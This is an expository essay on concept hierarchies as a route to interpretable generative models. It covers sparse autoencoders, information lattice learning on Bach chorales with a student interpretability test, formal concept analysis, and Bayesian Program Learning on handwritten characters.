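# Hierarchical concept learning as a route to interpretable generative models

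## What is a concept hierarchy, and how could it explain a generative model?

A generative model learns from examples, such as texts, photographs or recordings, and produces new ones of the same kind. People cannot tell how a large model works by reading the numbers inside it. One proposal for making such models understandable is to describe what a model has learned as a concept hierarchy, which consists of layers of concepts and rules for building each concept from simpler ones in the layer below.

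Bicycles are a convenient example because engineers have trained models to design them. In *BIKED*, Regenwetter, Curry and Ahmed (2021) collected about 4,500 designs from hundreds of designers and trained two small networks on them, one on tables of measurements and one on pictures. We could ask what a larger network of this kind, with several million weights (the numbers that training adjusts), has learned.

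A concept hierarchy could explain a generative model by describing its concepts in layers, along with how they relate. For example, a bicycle has a frame, two wheels, a saddle, handlebars and cranks; a wheel has a rim, a hub and spokes; the frame must reach both axles; and drop handlebars are common on road bikes and rare elsewhere. A flat list of features, meaning directions in the network's activity that seem to stand for something, might include spokes, drop handlebars, saddle, chain and road bike. People can read that list, but it leaves out how the parts make up a bicycle. The model's weights are a complete description, since anyone who has them can run the model, but a person learns almost nothing from reading them.

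The joining rules matter in practice. Regenwetter and colleagues generated designs along the straight line through the raw measurements of a dirt jump bike and a road bike. Those between the two bikes usually looked fine. Those beyond the road bike soon became unrealistic, and some were in disconnected pieces, because nothing in a flat list of measurements keeps the tubes attached. The same exercise worked better on the compressed description that the measurement network had learned, where going past the road bike produced something like a time-trial bike. The team still expected reliable bicycle generation to need explicit rule-based checks on geometry.

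Much larger models have similar trouble. Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, asked seven leading language models to draw animals on vehicles in SVG, a code that lists shapes and their coordinates. In two thirds of the 168 bicycle drawings, an AI judge found a wheel, frame, seat, pedal or handlebar missing or disconnected. The fraction is rough, since Castillo did not check whether the judge would give the same results on a second run. It also counts missing parts together with badly joined ones, though the first failure concerns the list of parts and the second concerns the rules for joining them.

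### How generative models produce output

A generative model is a model of a data distribution from which one can draw new examples. The distribution assigns high probability to things that resemble the data and very low probability to everything else.

An autoregressive language model treats a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from those before it:

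$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

To generate text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token, which is added to the input for the next prediction. The model generates an SVG drawing the same way. If it draws a bicycle and starts with the circle for the rear wheel, the coordinates of the frame, many tokens later, have to fit that circle. Any plan for the whole bicycle must therefore be in the network's internal activity or in text it has already written.

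An image diffusion model is trained on clean images to which a program has added varying amounts of random noise, and it learns to remove that noise. To generate an image, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. It works on the whole image at every step, although the image looks like static at first. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied this process in Stable Diffusion v1.4, a widely used image model, over 50 steps, each guided by a text prompt. Diffusion models can also generate text. The software developer Simon Willison described one example, DiffusionGemma, an open language model that Google released in 2026.

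### Latent variables, concepts and rules

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that one assumes helped to produce the data. The mathematician David Mumford, in *Pattern Theory*, takes speech as his example. A microphone records a pressure wave; the position of the speaker's mouth and throat, and the speech sound the speaker is making, stay hidden. Writing $x_o$ for what one observes and $x_h$ for what one does not, the model splits in two:

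$$\Pr(x_o, x_h)=\Pr(x_o \mid x_h)\,\Pr(x_h)$$

Read from the right, this describes how to generate a signal by first drawing the hidden causes, then drawing a signal that those causes would produce. We can use Bayes' rule to go the other way and infer the probable causes of a signal. If the data contain only pictures of bicycles, the purpose a bicycle's designer had in mind (racing, stunts, carrying cargo) is a latent variable.

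Here, a concept is a group of cases that someone or something treats as alike for some purpose, whether or not people have a word for it. "Wheel" is a concept, and so is a class of frames that a network treats alike because of some proportion nobody has named. Concepts are therefore different from features. *Position* (2025), a position paper on interpretability, reserves the term "interpretable feature" for a feature whose values track the presence or absence of a single concept, which many features may not do.

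A rule states how simpler parts or properties combine, or how often they occur. Some rules are strict, such as the requirement in many languages that an adjective agree with its noun in number and gender. Others are probabilistic. In Mumford's example, "sky" is more likely than "cry" after "blue". *Towards a universal language of concepts* (Parab, 2026) surveys models that build concepts from parts, sub-parts and relations. These models express the rules as a grammar, much as the definition of a programming language specifies which strings count as programs.

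### Kinds, parts and levels of detail

"Hierarchy" has at least three meanings in this literature.

In a kind hierarchy, each concept is a kind of the concept above it. A poodle is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal, so whatever is true of all dogs is true of poodles. The usual human reference is WordNet, an English dictionary that researchers at Princeton University built by hand, starting in the 1980s. It groups words that share a sense into one entry and links each entry to more general ones, so a program can trace a path from "poodle" to "animal" and measure how far apart two senses are. However, WordNet reflects its editors' decisions, and everyday human categories do not always nest so neatly.

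A part hierarchy orders concepts by the relation "is a part of". A spoke is part of a wheel, which is part of a bicycle. Properties do not pass down this hierarchy, so a round wheel can have straight spokes. BIKED contains both orderings, by kind and by part. It has a class label for each design and separate images of the design's frame, saddle, handlebars, wheels and cranks. The two orderings also interact, since a track bike is a kind of bicycle identified mainly by one part, its single-speed drivetrain.

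In a coarse-to-fine hierarchy, each layer fixes more detail than the one before. Tinaz and colleagues found this order in Stable Diffusion by reading the network's activity at the beginning, middle and end of generation. After the first pass through the network, when the output still showed no recognisable objects, they could predict roughly where each object would end up. The predicted and actual regions overlapped by about 26% of their combined area, so the predictions were crude but informative. By the midpoint, layout was mostly settled but style could still change. Near the end, only texture could change.

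Papers often shift from one of these orderings to another. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) calls "peacock" a high-level concept and "beak" a low-level one, and ties the two to the amount of noise in a diffusion model: enough noise hides the beak but not the peacock. But a beak is a part of a peacock, while noise removes detail of every sort, including detail that belongs to no part. Results can also shift from a coarse-to-fine sequence to a division into parts. When Tinaz and colleagues traced the region that the model's activity marked as "church", the region at the end of generation left out the doors and windows, apparently because these had been assigned to more specific concepts.

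Fine detail does not always depend on the coarse layer above it. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes experiments that add noise to an image and then use a diffusion model to remove it. At an intermediate noise level, the class of the image changes abruptly, but some low-level features of the original survive and become part of the new object.

Confusing these orderings matters because each needs different tests. If a network represents kinds properly, its dog feature should be active on every image of a poodle. This kind of test does not work for parts, because a close-up of a spoke need not show a bicycle. A coarse-to-fine claim needs evidence about order or resolution, which the other two do not require.

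### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers most often find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. They use this extra network because a model may store more features than it has neurons, a hypothesis called superposition. The model would do this by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly, so single neurons would respond to unrelated things.

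An SAE takes the larger model's activity at one point, a list of numbers $x$, and computes a much longer list $f(x)$ in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry belongs to one direction in a learned dictionary. Adding up the active directions, each multiplied by its entry, gives a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of the original activity. Training pulls two ways. The reconstruction should be accurate, and it should use few features. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, minimise

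$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$$

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, the second counts the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the price of each one. Other versions penalise the total strength of the active features, or simply keep the $k$ strongest and set the rest to zero, as Tinaz and colleagues did.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE had trained only on text. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

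The objective does not reward arranging features in layers or making them understandable to people. The result is a flat list, and the pressure to use few features can even damage a hierarchy. In feature absorption, for example, a general feature fails to activate on cases that a more specific one covers. Any hierarchy has to come from further analysis or a changed design.

### Four claims about a hierarchy

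The idea that a good generative model should have layers is much older than SAEs. Pattern theory, which the mathematician Ulf Grenander founded, models signals through hidden variables and groups small units into larger ones, as speech sounds form syllables, words and sentences. Grenander's favoured test of a model was to draw random samples from it and see whether they resembled real signals. This test is hard because natural signals have many layers of structure and a model usually captures only a few. *The Helmholtz Machine* (Dayan, Hinton and colleagues, 1995) turned a similar idea into a neural network, and *The wake-sleep algorithm for unsupervised neural networks* (Hinton, Dayan and colleagues, 1995) gave a simple way to train one. In the "wake" phase, real data pass upward through the layers, and the downward connections learn to reconstruct each layer from the one above. In the "sleep"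 phase, the network generates data from the top down, and the upward connections learn to recover the hidden activity that produced them.

A layered model that generates good samples may still be hard to understand, and a tidy diagram may describe something other than the model. It helps to separate four claims that a proposed hierarchy may make:

1. *Data fit*: the hierarchy describes the structure of the data.
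2. *Faithfulness*: it describes what the model computes.
3. *Readability*: people can understand it.
4. *Human match*: it agrees with concepts people already have.

Each can hold without the next. Hinton and colleagues give an example of data fit without faithfulness. They generated images of four by four pixels from a two-level recipe: first choose vertical or horizontal, then decide separately whether each bar of that orientation appears. The recipe therefore describes the data perfectly. A network trained on two million of these images learned a readable version of the recipe, but only because the researchers had allowed only positive connections to the pixels. Without that restriction, the trained networks produced the correct distribution "in a much more complicated way" and needed more units at the top. So matching the recipe's output does not show that a model uses the recipe.

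Evidence for faithfulness has to come from inside the model, usually from changing something there and observing the output. Tinaz and colleagues strengthened the features for "bee", "book" or "dog" in one quarter of the image and suppressed them elsewhere. The object moved to the chosen quarter when they did this early in generation, but the same edit failed from the midpoint on. This is good evidence that those features help set the layout early on, though the edits had to be strong, perhaps because other pathways in the network bypass the features. It does not show that the model uses a whole hierarchy of such features. Templeton and colleagues also steered their model by editing features, but said they lacked rigorous methods for judging whether features capture the model's computation.

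A description of a model can be faithful without being readable. The wiring of a deep network, for example, is a layered description that is true in every detail, because each unit is an exact function of units in the layer below, but nobody can follow it. Translating the wiring into millions of features would not help much if a reader had to go through them all.

A concept hierarchy can be easy to read without matching the concepts people hold. For example, a learned hierarchy might contain the correct and easily understood rule that a bicycle's chain joins the cranks to the rear wheel. But Rebecca Lawson's *The science of cycology* found that people make frequent and serious mistakes about how a bicycle fits together, such as running the chain around both wheels, and that even bicycle experts sometimes make such mistakes. A generative model that matched this mistaken concept would draw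 bicycles with the chain around both wheels, where it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered.

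## How can a layered set of readable rules be learned from data?

One way to get readable rules is to search the data for them directly, without training a neural network. *Information Lattice Learning* (Yu, Evans and Varshney, 2023) describes a method that takes a distribution, such as how often each chord occurs in Bach's chorales, and looks for a few simple statements that together account for most of it. One statement it found is that the soprano sings higher than the bass.

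In Yu and colleagues' introductory example, two people, Tom and Jerry, each play one note at a time on a 12-key piano, and a 12-by-12 grid records which pairs of notes occur. The researchers consider two patterns obvious to a person: Jerry always plays the higher key, and Tom plays only black keys. These patterns give six natural groups of points, one for "Jerry higher" and one for each of Tom's five black keys. When the team ran a standard clustering algorithm on the grid and on several transformed versions of it, no cluster came close to any of the six groups. Even in the best match, the cluster and the group shared fewer than half of their combined points. Clustering puts nearby points together, but two points where Tom plays the same black key can lie far apart on the grid.

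### Signals, partitions and rules

The method starts from a signal, a function $\xi$ that assigns a non-negative number to each item in a finite set $X$. The numbers might be the probabilities of chords or the brightness of pixels. The paper's smallest example is a biased die that lands on faces 1 to 6 with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1.

A partition divides the items into cells so that each item belongs to exactly one cell. The cells are the concepts. Splitting the faces into {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6} gives the concepts "odd" and "even", and splitting them into {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6} gives "small" and "large".

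A rule is the signal summed over each cell $C$ of a partition:

$$r(C)=\sum_{x\in C}\xi(x)$$

For the die, the parity rule is "odd 0.6, even 0.4" and the size rule is "small 0.7, large 0.3". These rules are frequencies and allow exceptions. A strict law is the special case in which one cell has probability 1.

One partition is coarser than another if each of its cells is a union of the other's cells. The small/large partition is coarser than {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} because it merges the first two pairs. Neither is coarser or finer than odd/even. Any two partitions have a join, the coarsest partition that keeps all the distinctions of both, and a meet, the finest partition that is coarser than both. The join of odd/even and small/large is {1, 3}, {2, 4}, {5}, {6}, and their meet puts all six faces in one cell.

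Mathematicians call an ordered collection with joins and meets a lattice. Attaching a rule to each partition gives an information lattice. The term comes from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who presented a version of the idea in 1950. Yu, Varshney and colleagues report in *(Re)discovering Laws of Music Theory Using Information Lattice Learning* that they developed their more general version before they knew of Shannon's.

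The meaning of the layers depends on the items. If the items are chords, the lattice gives a hierarchy of kinds, since a C major triad is a kind of major triad, which is a kind of triad. If the items are pixels, the cells are regions of a picture, and the layers run from coarse to fine because a coarser partition has less spatial detail.

### What two rules keep of a biased die

Projection goes from a signal to a rule. It discards information, and *Semantic Compression with Information Lattice Learning* (2024) describes it as a form of lossy compression. Lifting goes from rules back to a signal. Many signals usually satisfy the same rules, so the method picks the most uniform one, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squares, to avoid adding distinctions that the rules do not require.

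Suppose we keep only two facts about the die: it lands on 1 to 4 with probability 0.7, and it lands on an odd face with probability 0.6. Lifting solves

$$\min_{\eta\ge 0}\ \sum_{x=1}^{6}\eta(x)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \eta(1)+\eta(3)+\eta(5)=0.6,\quad \eta(1)+\eta(2)+\eta(3)+\eta(4)=0.7$$

with all six probabilities adding up to 1. Neither rule separates face 1 from face 3, so both get the same probability, $a$. Faces 2 and 4 must then get $0.35-a$ each, face 5 gets $0.6-2a$ and face 6 gets $2a-0.3$. The sum of squares is smallest at $a=5/24$.

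| Face | True probability | Recovered from the two rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.208 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.142 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.208 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.142 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.183 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.117 |

The recovered die has exactly the right chance of landing odd and of landing small. But it gives 1 and 3 equal chances, although the real die lands on 3 three times as often as on 1. It also makes 1 more likely than 2, although the real die lands on 2 twice as often as on 1. Assuming a fair die gives a total squared error of 0.033, and the two rules reduce this to 0.026, a drop of less than a quarter.

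Information is lost when the partitions are too coarse, even in combination, or when the preference for uniformity is wrong for the signal. Here, nearly all of the error comes from the partitions. Even if we knew the exact probability of every cell in the join, the squared error would still be 0.025, because no rule on those cells can distinguish 1 from 3. Rules can therefore be true of a distribution and still leave most of it unexplained, which we can detect only by comparing with the original signal.

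### Choosing the rules

Yu and colleagues want a small set of simple rules whose lifting comes close to the original signal. Writing $\uparrow\! R$ for the signal lifted from a rule set $R$, and $\Delta$ for a measure of the mismatch, they pose the problem as

$$\min_{R}\ \Delta(\uparrow\! R,\ \xi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R \text{ is minimal and } \mathrm{Ent}(r)\le\varepsilon \text{ for every rule } r \text{ in } R$$

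"Minimal" means that dropping any rule would change the lifted signal. $\mathrm{Ent}(r)$ is the rule's Shannon entropy, which is low when a few cells hold most of the probability. The size rule has an entropy of 0.88 bits, the parity rule 0.97 bits, and the rule on the three pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} 1.57 bits. A cap of one bit would admit the first two rules and exclude the third.

Low entropy alone does not make a rule readable. Separating 2, 3 and 5 from 1, 4 and 6 also gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so this rule has the same entropy as the size rule. But the split looks arbitrary until the reader learns that 2, 3 and 5 are the primes, so a readable rule needs a description of the partition as well as its probabilities.

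Instead of searching every partition, the method first builds a much smaller lattice and searches only that. Most partitions have no short description, and their number grows quickly with the number of items. Six faces have 203 partitions, ten items have 115,975, and twenty have more than 50 trillion.

The building phase uses no data. It starts from simple operations on numbers, such as selecting some coordinates, sorting, adding, subtracting, and dividing by a number from 2 to 19 and keeping either the quotient or the remainder. It then chains these operations into longer functions, and each function partitions the items by putting those with the same output in the same cell. For example, the chain "subtract, then take the remainder after dividing by 12" groups pairs of notes by the distance between them, ignoring octaves. Such a chain is in effect a very short program, an idea that other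 methods develop much further.

Partitions also come from symmetries, such as shifts, rotations and reflections. Two items share a cell if some allowed transformation turns one into the other. In MIDI, a standard digital music format, each semitone has a number and middle C is 60, so (67, 64, 60) is a C major triad. Suppose the allowed transformations are moving any note by 12, moving all the notes together by 1, reordering the notes, and any combination of these. They can turn this triad into every other major triad, but not into a minor triad. The cell is therefore the concept "major triad", although nobody has supplied the term.

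The program sorts all these partitions from coarse to fine and adds their joins and meets, often stopping early because long combinations become hard to describe. Each partition has a tag that records the operations that produced it, and people interpret a rule by reading its tag.

The search phase is greedy, which means that it adds the best available rule at each step and does not look ahead. It runs as follows:

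1. Start with no rules, so that the lifted signal is uniform.
2. Project the lifted signal and the real signal onto each allowed partition, and find the partition where they differ most.
3. Add the real signal's rule on that partition, and drop any earlier rule on a coarser partition that the new rule makes redundant.
4. Lift the new rule set and repeat until the remaining differences are small.
5. Raise the entropy cap and continue with more complex rules.

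If parity and size were the only candidate rules for the die, the search would begin with parity. A fair die lands on an odd face half the time, which is 0.1 away from the true probability, and its chance of landing on 1 to 4 is off by only 0.033. After the search adds the parity rule, the lifted die gives each odd face 0.2 and each even face 0.133. The chance of 1 to 4 is still 0.667, so the search adds the size rule next. This procedure takes little computation, but it may not find the best set of rules.

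The output is a rule trace, which lists the rules in the order they entered and the signal recovered at each stage. In one demonstration, the signal was a picture of a handwritten 7 and the lattice had 21 partitions. The search first chose separate rules for horizontal and vertical strips. Later, when the cap allowed it, the search replaced both with a rule on square blocks, because the blocks determine the strips.

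Because of these replacements, the final rules form a short, flat list in which no rule is on a coarser partition than another. Each rule still has a readable definition and a known place in the lattice. The layers are in the lattice that the program searched and in the trace, where a reader can see finer rules replace coarser ones.

### Rules from Bach's chorales

The main application is music. Yu and colleagues first counted how often each pair of soprano and bass notes occurred in Bach chorales. The first rule in the trace was that the soprano is higher than the bass. Later rules gave each voice's usual range, the notes of the scale it mostly used, and the intervals between the two voices, most of which were consonant. These rules cover most of the basic textbook rules for two voices sounding together.

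For the full study, they used all four voices in 370 chorales and added rules about sequences, such as which type of chord tends to follow another. Grouping chords into types helps because the same sequence of types occurs often, even though an exact sequence of chords may occur once or never. One learned rule was that a dominant seventh chord, which sounds tense, usually leads to the home chord of the key.

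The team compared the results with 75 topics from a music theory review course at the University of Illinois. The input contained only pitches and durations, so it lacked information that seven of the topics depended on, such as accents and note spelling (F sharp and G flat have the same pitch number). The method recovered 45 of the remaining 68 topics, or 66%.

Of the 23 topics it missed, 18 involved longer-range structure, including changes of key, musical forms and harmonic function, meaning a chord's tendency to lead to other chords or to stay at rest. The learned rules describe transitions between types of chord, but covering these topics requires grouping the transitions themselves into types. The other five needed special encodings that the lattice did not contain. The paper's summary chart lists the 18 topics as "hinted" at, which overstates the result because they include the form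 of a whole piece.

This is good evidence of human match, since the program learned much of what textbooks contain without being given one. But the 66% figure measures how much of the curriculum the rules cover, not how many of the learned rules have no match in the curriculum or how many of those are worth knowing. The authors also did the matching themselves, and some matches are easy. For example, "pitch class", which treats all Cs as the same note, is the remainder after dividing a pitch number by 12.

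Some rules were new to the curriculum, and Yu and colleagues describe three that interested their colleagues in the music school:

- A tritone is an unstable interval of six semitones that normally resolves to a stable one. In the chorales it sometimes moves consistently to another dissonance instead, such as a minor seventh.
- Several rule traces used an "interval of intervals", the difference between two distances within a chord.
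- Musicians traditionally describe chords by figured bass, which gives the lowest note and the intervals above it. The method's next-best description was "figured soprano", which starts from the highest note.

The figured soprano result is the best known of these, but the soprano rule is only slightly simpler than the alto and tenor rules. The rule based on the bass had an entropy of 4.34, against 4.76 for the soprano, 4.78 for the alto and 4.80 for the tenor, so the bass clearly gives the simplest description of Bach's chords. Casey Sokol, a music professor at York University in Canada, had independently developed exercises in figured soprano, and described them as "not anything new in their ideation". The finding is therefore better described as a neglected idea that the method also reached than as a discovery about Bach.

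### Could students interpret the rules?

*Human Evaluation of Interpretability* (Yu, Taube and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people could understand the rules. The test was a two-week homework assignment for 23 students in a joint computer science and music degree, none of whom had seen the system's rules before. After about an hour of written instructions, the students interpreted 25 rules, each shown as a bar chart with the operations that defined its partition. Eleven rules described single chords and 14 described a chord given the one before it. Students got no credit for restating the chart; they had to explain the music behind it.

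Each rule was worth two points. The teaching staff drew up a list of expected musical terms, then discussed it with the students in class after the homework was due. Students could object to terms or argue for new ones, and the staff graded the answers against the revised list.

| Score out of 50 | Students |
|---|---|
| 50 | 3 |
| 40–49 | 7 |
| 30–39 | 2 |
| 20–29 | 4 |
| 10–19 | 1 |
| 1–9 | 1 |
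| 0 (did not do the homework) | 5 |

Twelve of the 18 students who took part scored at least 30, the pass mark the team used in a later article. Those twelve were about half of the class. A common mistake was to reverse the conditional rules, reading the chance of the present chord given the previous one as the chance of the previous chord given the present one. O'Boyle (2023), in *(Re)discovering music theory*, an account for the University of Illinois, reported correct interpretations in "a vast majority of the cases", but the scores are lower than that suggests. The 18 students together earned somewhere between 64% and 80% of the available points.

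The result still shows that people with some training can read many of these rules, which is more than most interpretability methods have shown. But the test was limited. The team chose rules that each contained at least one idea from standard theory, so students could score well by recognising what they had already learned. The students also had a reason to argue for terms that matched their own answers. The team left out the descriptions based on symmetry because the students did not know the mathematics, so there is no evidence about whether people can read that part of the method's vocabulary.

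Yu and colleagues later reported a score of 0.82 out of 1 on a published ten-item questionnaire that measures how well explanations convey causes to a person. They filled in the questionnaire themselves instead of giving it to the students, and they used the same average from the homework scores for four of the ten ratings. The 0.82 therefore adds little to the homework result.

### The rules as a graphical model

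A probabilistic graphical model represents a distribution over many variables with a diagram of how they are connected. Yu and Varshney (2026), in *Information Lattice Learning as Probabilistic Graphical Model Structure Learning*, show how to translate learned rules into this form. A partition turns a detailed outcome into a simpler variable, for example by reducing a die roll to odd or even. A rule is the distribution of that simpler variable, called a marginal. A rule set is therefore a list of constraints on the full distribution, and lifting picks the distribution that meets them while adding as few assumptions as possible.

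The translation is neatest if lifting maximises Shannon entropy in place of minimising the sum of squares. The answer is then typically a product with one factor for each rule. For the die,

$$\hat p(x)\ \propto\ \phi_1(\text{parity of } x)\;\phi_2(\text{size of } x)$$

With factors of 0.6 for odd, 0.4 for even, 0.35 for small and 0.30 for large, the six faces get 0.21, 0.14, 0.21, 0.14, 0.18 and 0.12. These are close to the earlier values. The sum-of-squares version has a similar structure but adds the contributions instead of multiplying them, so an odd face gets 0.067 more than an even face of the same size.

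This form shows that the two rules omit the association between parity and size. The two are independent in the product, but on the real die a large face is odd two times in three and a small face four times in seven. Keeping that association would require adding a rule on the join of the two partitions.

An arrow in the lattice means only that one partition is coarser than another. The diagram looks like a Bayesian network, a graphical model in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which, but its arrows do not mean that whatever produced the data chose the coarse category first and filled in the details later. Yu and Varshney describe the lattice as a space in which to search for a model, not as the model itself.

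Several rule sets can give the same distribution. If a die had the six probabilities in the product above, the parity and size rules would recover them exactly, and so would a single rule on the four cells {1, 3}, {2, 4}, {5} and {6}. The preference for low entropy favours the two separate rules because each is simpler. Their simplicity is a reason to find them easier to read, but not evidence that the die was made that way.

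### Formal concept analysis

An older method, formal concept analysis, also learns a lattice of concepts from data, but it needs people to supply the attributes. Rudolf Wille and a group in Darmstadt developed it from the early 1980s. It starts from a table of which objects have which attributes:

| | Drop handlebars | Flat handlebars | Several gears | Single speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road bike | × | | × | |
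| Track bike | × | | | × |
| Dirt jump bike | | × | | × |

*Formal Concept Analysis* (2025) defines a formal concept as a set of objects together with all the attributes they share, where no other object has all of those attributes. Road and track bikes form a concept with the attribute "drop handlebars" because they share only that attribute and no other bike has it. Track and dirt jump bikes form another with "single speed". The track bike alone forms a third, with both attributes.

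One concept is below another if its objects are a subset of the other's, so its objects share at least as many attributes. This ordering gives a hierarchy of kinds in which a concept can have several parents. Here the track bike is below both "drop handlebars" and "single speed", whereas a tree would allow it only one parent.

The lattice in formal concept analysis orders individual concepts, placing dogs below mammals and mammals below animals. Information lattice learning instead orders whole partitions by how finely they divide things. For example, the division of living things into species is finer than the division into classes, which is finer than the division into kingdoms. A partition must have a place for every possible item, including items nobody has seen or named. Yu and colleagues consider this an advantage for discovery, because an unfamiliar chord still falls into some cell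 of the partition and may suggest a new way to compose.

Their method also records how often each cell occurs, while the basic form of formal concept analysis records only whether an object has an attribute. However, a reader understands "single speed" in the bicycle table at once, but has to work out what a remainder after division means for a chord. Formal concept analysis can combine the attributes people chose, but it cannot invent new ones. Researchers have since applied concept lattices to neural networks, as in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) and *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (2026).

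### Limits as an explanation of a generative model

Yu and colleagues designed information lattice learning to explain data, not to generate it. In *The Information Lattice Transform*, Varshney (2025) treats the distribution as known or already estimated before the search for rules begins. The method favours simplicity over accuracy when the two conflict.

Lifting produces a distribution, so one can draw new examples from it. Yu and colleagues report that music sampled this way sounds pleasant once the system has learned enough rules, though that is their own judgement. For composing, they prefer a more controlled approach in which people combine the harmony of one piece with the rhythm of another. Kocree, a company Varshney co-founded, has built a music platform on this idea.

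The method would be hard to scale up because lifting must assign a probability to every possible item. This is manageable for a die. In the handwriting demonstration, the items were the 784 pixels of one picture, so the rules explain only that particular 7. To explain a model that generates pictures of sevens, each item would have to be a whole picture, and there are $2^{784}$ possible pictures even if pixels are only black or white. One could still estimate individual rules by generating many pictures and counting how many fall in each cell, but it would be difficult to check how much of the distribution the rules recover together. Yu and Varshney acknowledge that lifting can take a lot of computation in large spaces and suggest trying approximate methods from graphical models.

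The starting operations also favour rules that people will recognise. They come from Core Knowledge, a psychological theory about abilities humans have from birth, such as handling small numbers and simple shapes. O'Boyle quotes Varshney as saying that the method works with "no prior knowledge built in". The method is not given chords or scales, but its operations and input format do contain prior knowledge. MIDI numbers already divide the octave into 12 equal steps, and dividing by 12 is one of the starting operations. So is sorting two notes by pitch, the only operation needed to find "Jerry higher" in the Tom and Jerry example.

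The same applies to another of the paper's comparisons. The method recovered four of five standard chord operations: moving a note by an octave, reordering the voices, moving the whole chord, and turning it upside down. All four are shifts, reorderings or reflections, so the lattice was almost certain to contain them. Yu and colleagues accept the general point, and compare the choice of lattice to a language that shapes what its speakers can express.

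An experiment in chemistry shows that the data still influenced the results. The team applied the same lattice and settings to a list of which pairs of the 20 lightest elements form compounds. The remainder after dividing by 12 had been important for music, but for chemistry the search selected the remainder after dividing by 8. This sorts the light elements into the main groups of the periodic table, except that hydrogen is grouped with fluorine and chlorine. Both operations were available in both cases, so the data determined which one mattered. Agreement with human concepts is therefore partly built in and partly learned, and a fair test would compare these results with those from a lattice built on less human-like operations.

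The last difficulty is faithfulness. Rules learned from a network's outputs describe its behaviour but may not reveal its mechanism, as Hinton and colleagues' bar images showed. For example, two different programs could simulate the die recovered earlier. One might choose small or large first and then pick a face. The other might pick at random from a list of 120 entries, with 25 each for faces 1 and 3, 17 each for 2 and 4, 22 for 5 and 14 for 6. Both would yield the same parity and size rules, but the second has no step that deals with size or parity.

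Yu and colleagues suggest applying their method to signals from inside a network, such as a language model's attention matrices, which record how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. The resulting rules would be closer to the model's workings, but they would still be summaries of observed numbers. Yu and Varshney state that such rules do not predict the effect of an intervention without further assumptions, so researchers would still have to test them by changing the network's activity.

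## How can complex concepts be written as programs made of simpler ones?

In information lattice learning, a concept is a short chain of operations that sorts items into groups. A full program can also repeat steps, make random choices, call other programs and produce new items. Some researchers therefore treat a concept as a small program that generates its own examples.

A program for a bicycle wheel could draw a small circle for the hub and a large one for the rim, then draw a line from hub to rim and turn by 360/*n* degrees, repeating these two steps *n* times. If the program picks *n* at random, each run draws a new wheel. A program for a bicycle can call the wheel program twice.

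Learning a concept then means finding a program that could have produced the examples. *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning* (2023), a study of how people learn made-up figures, describes this as a search for the best program under a Bayesian score:

$$P(\text{program}\mid\text{examples})\ \propto\ P(\text{examples}\mid\text{program})\;P(\text{program})$$

The first factor on the right favours programs that would often produce such examples. The second usually favours short programs.

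### Bayesian Program Learning

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, applied this idea to handwriting. They collected Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems, with both images and recordings of the pen's movements. Their method, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), describes a character in layers:

1. A *sub-stroke* is a short movement between brief pauses of the pen. BPL learns a library of common ones.
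2. A *stroke* runs from putting the pen down to lifting it, and consists of one or more sub-strokes.
3. A *relation* says where a stroke begins: at the start of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or independently.
4. A *character type*, such as the letter T, is a set of strokes with their relations.
5. A *token* is one drawing of that character.

To invent a character type, BPL picks the number of strokes and sub-strokes, chooses each movement given the one before, sets the shape and size of the curves, and picks the relations. To draw a token, it adds small errors to the curves, places the strokes, stretches or tilts the whole character, and inks the pixels. With $\psi$ for the type, $\theta^{(m)}$ for the movements behind drawing $m$, and $I^{(m)}$ for its image, the model is

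$$P(\psi,\theta^{(1)},\dots,\theta^{(M)},I^{(1)},\dots,I^{(M)})=P(\psi)\prod_{m=1}^{M}P(I^{(m)}\mid\theta^{(m)})\,P(\theta^{(m)}\mid\psi)$$

Sub-strokes, strokes and characters form a part hierarchy. The step from type to token links a kind to its members.

BPL learns its probabilities from images and pen movements for characters in 30 alphabets. For a new character, it gets only an image. A fast procedure proposes several programs, each describing a way someone could have drawn the character, and a slower search improves the most promising ones. To judge whether a second image shows the same character, BPL refits those programs to the second image and checks how well they explain it.

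In the main test, people and models saw one image of a new character and had to find it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

| | Errors, 30 background alphabets | Errors, two sets of 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.3% and 4.0% |
| BPL limited to one stroke per character | 14.0% | |
| Siamese network (trained to compare pairs) | 8.0% | |
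| Standard image network | 13.5% | 24.0% and 22.3% |

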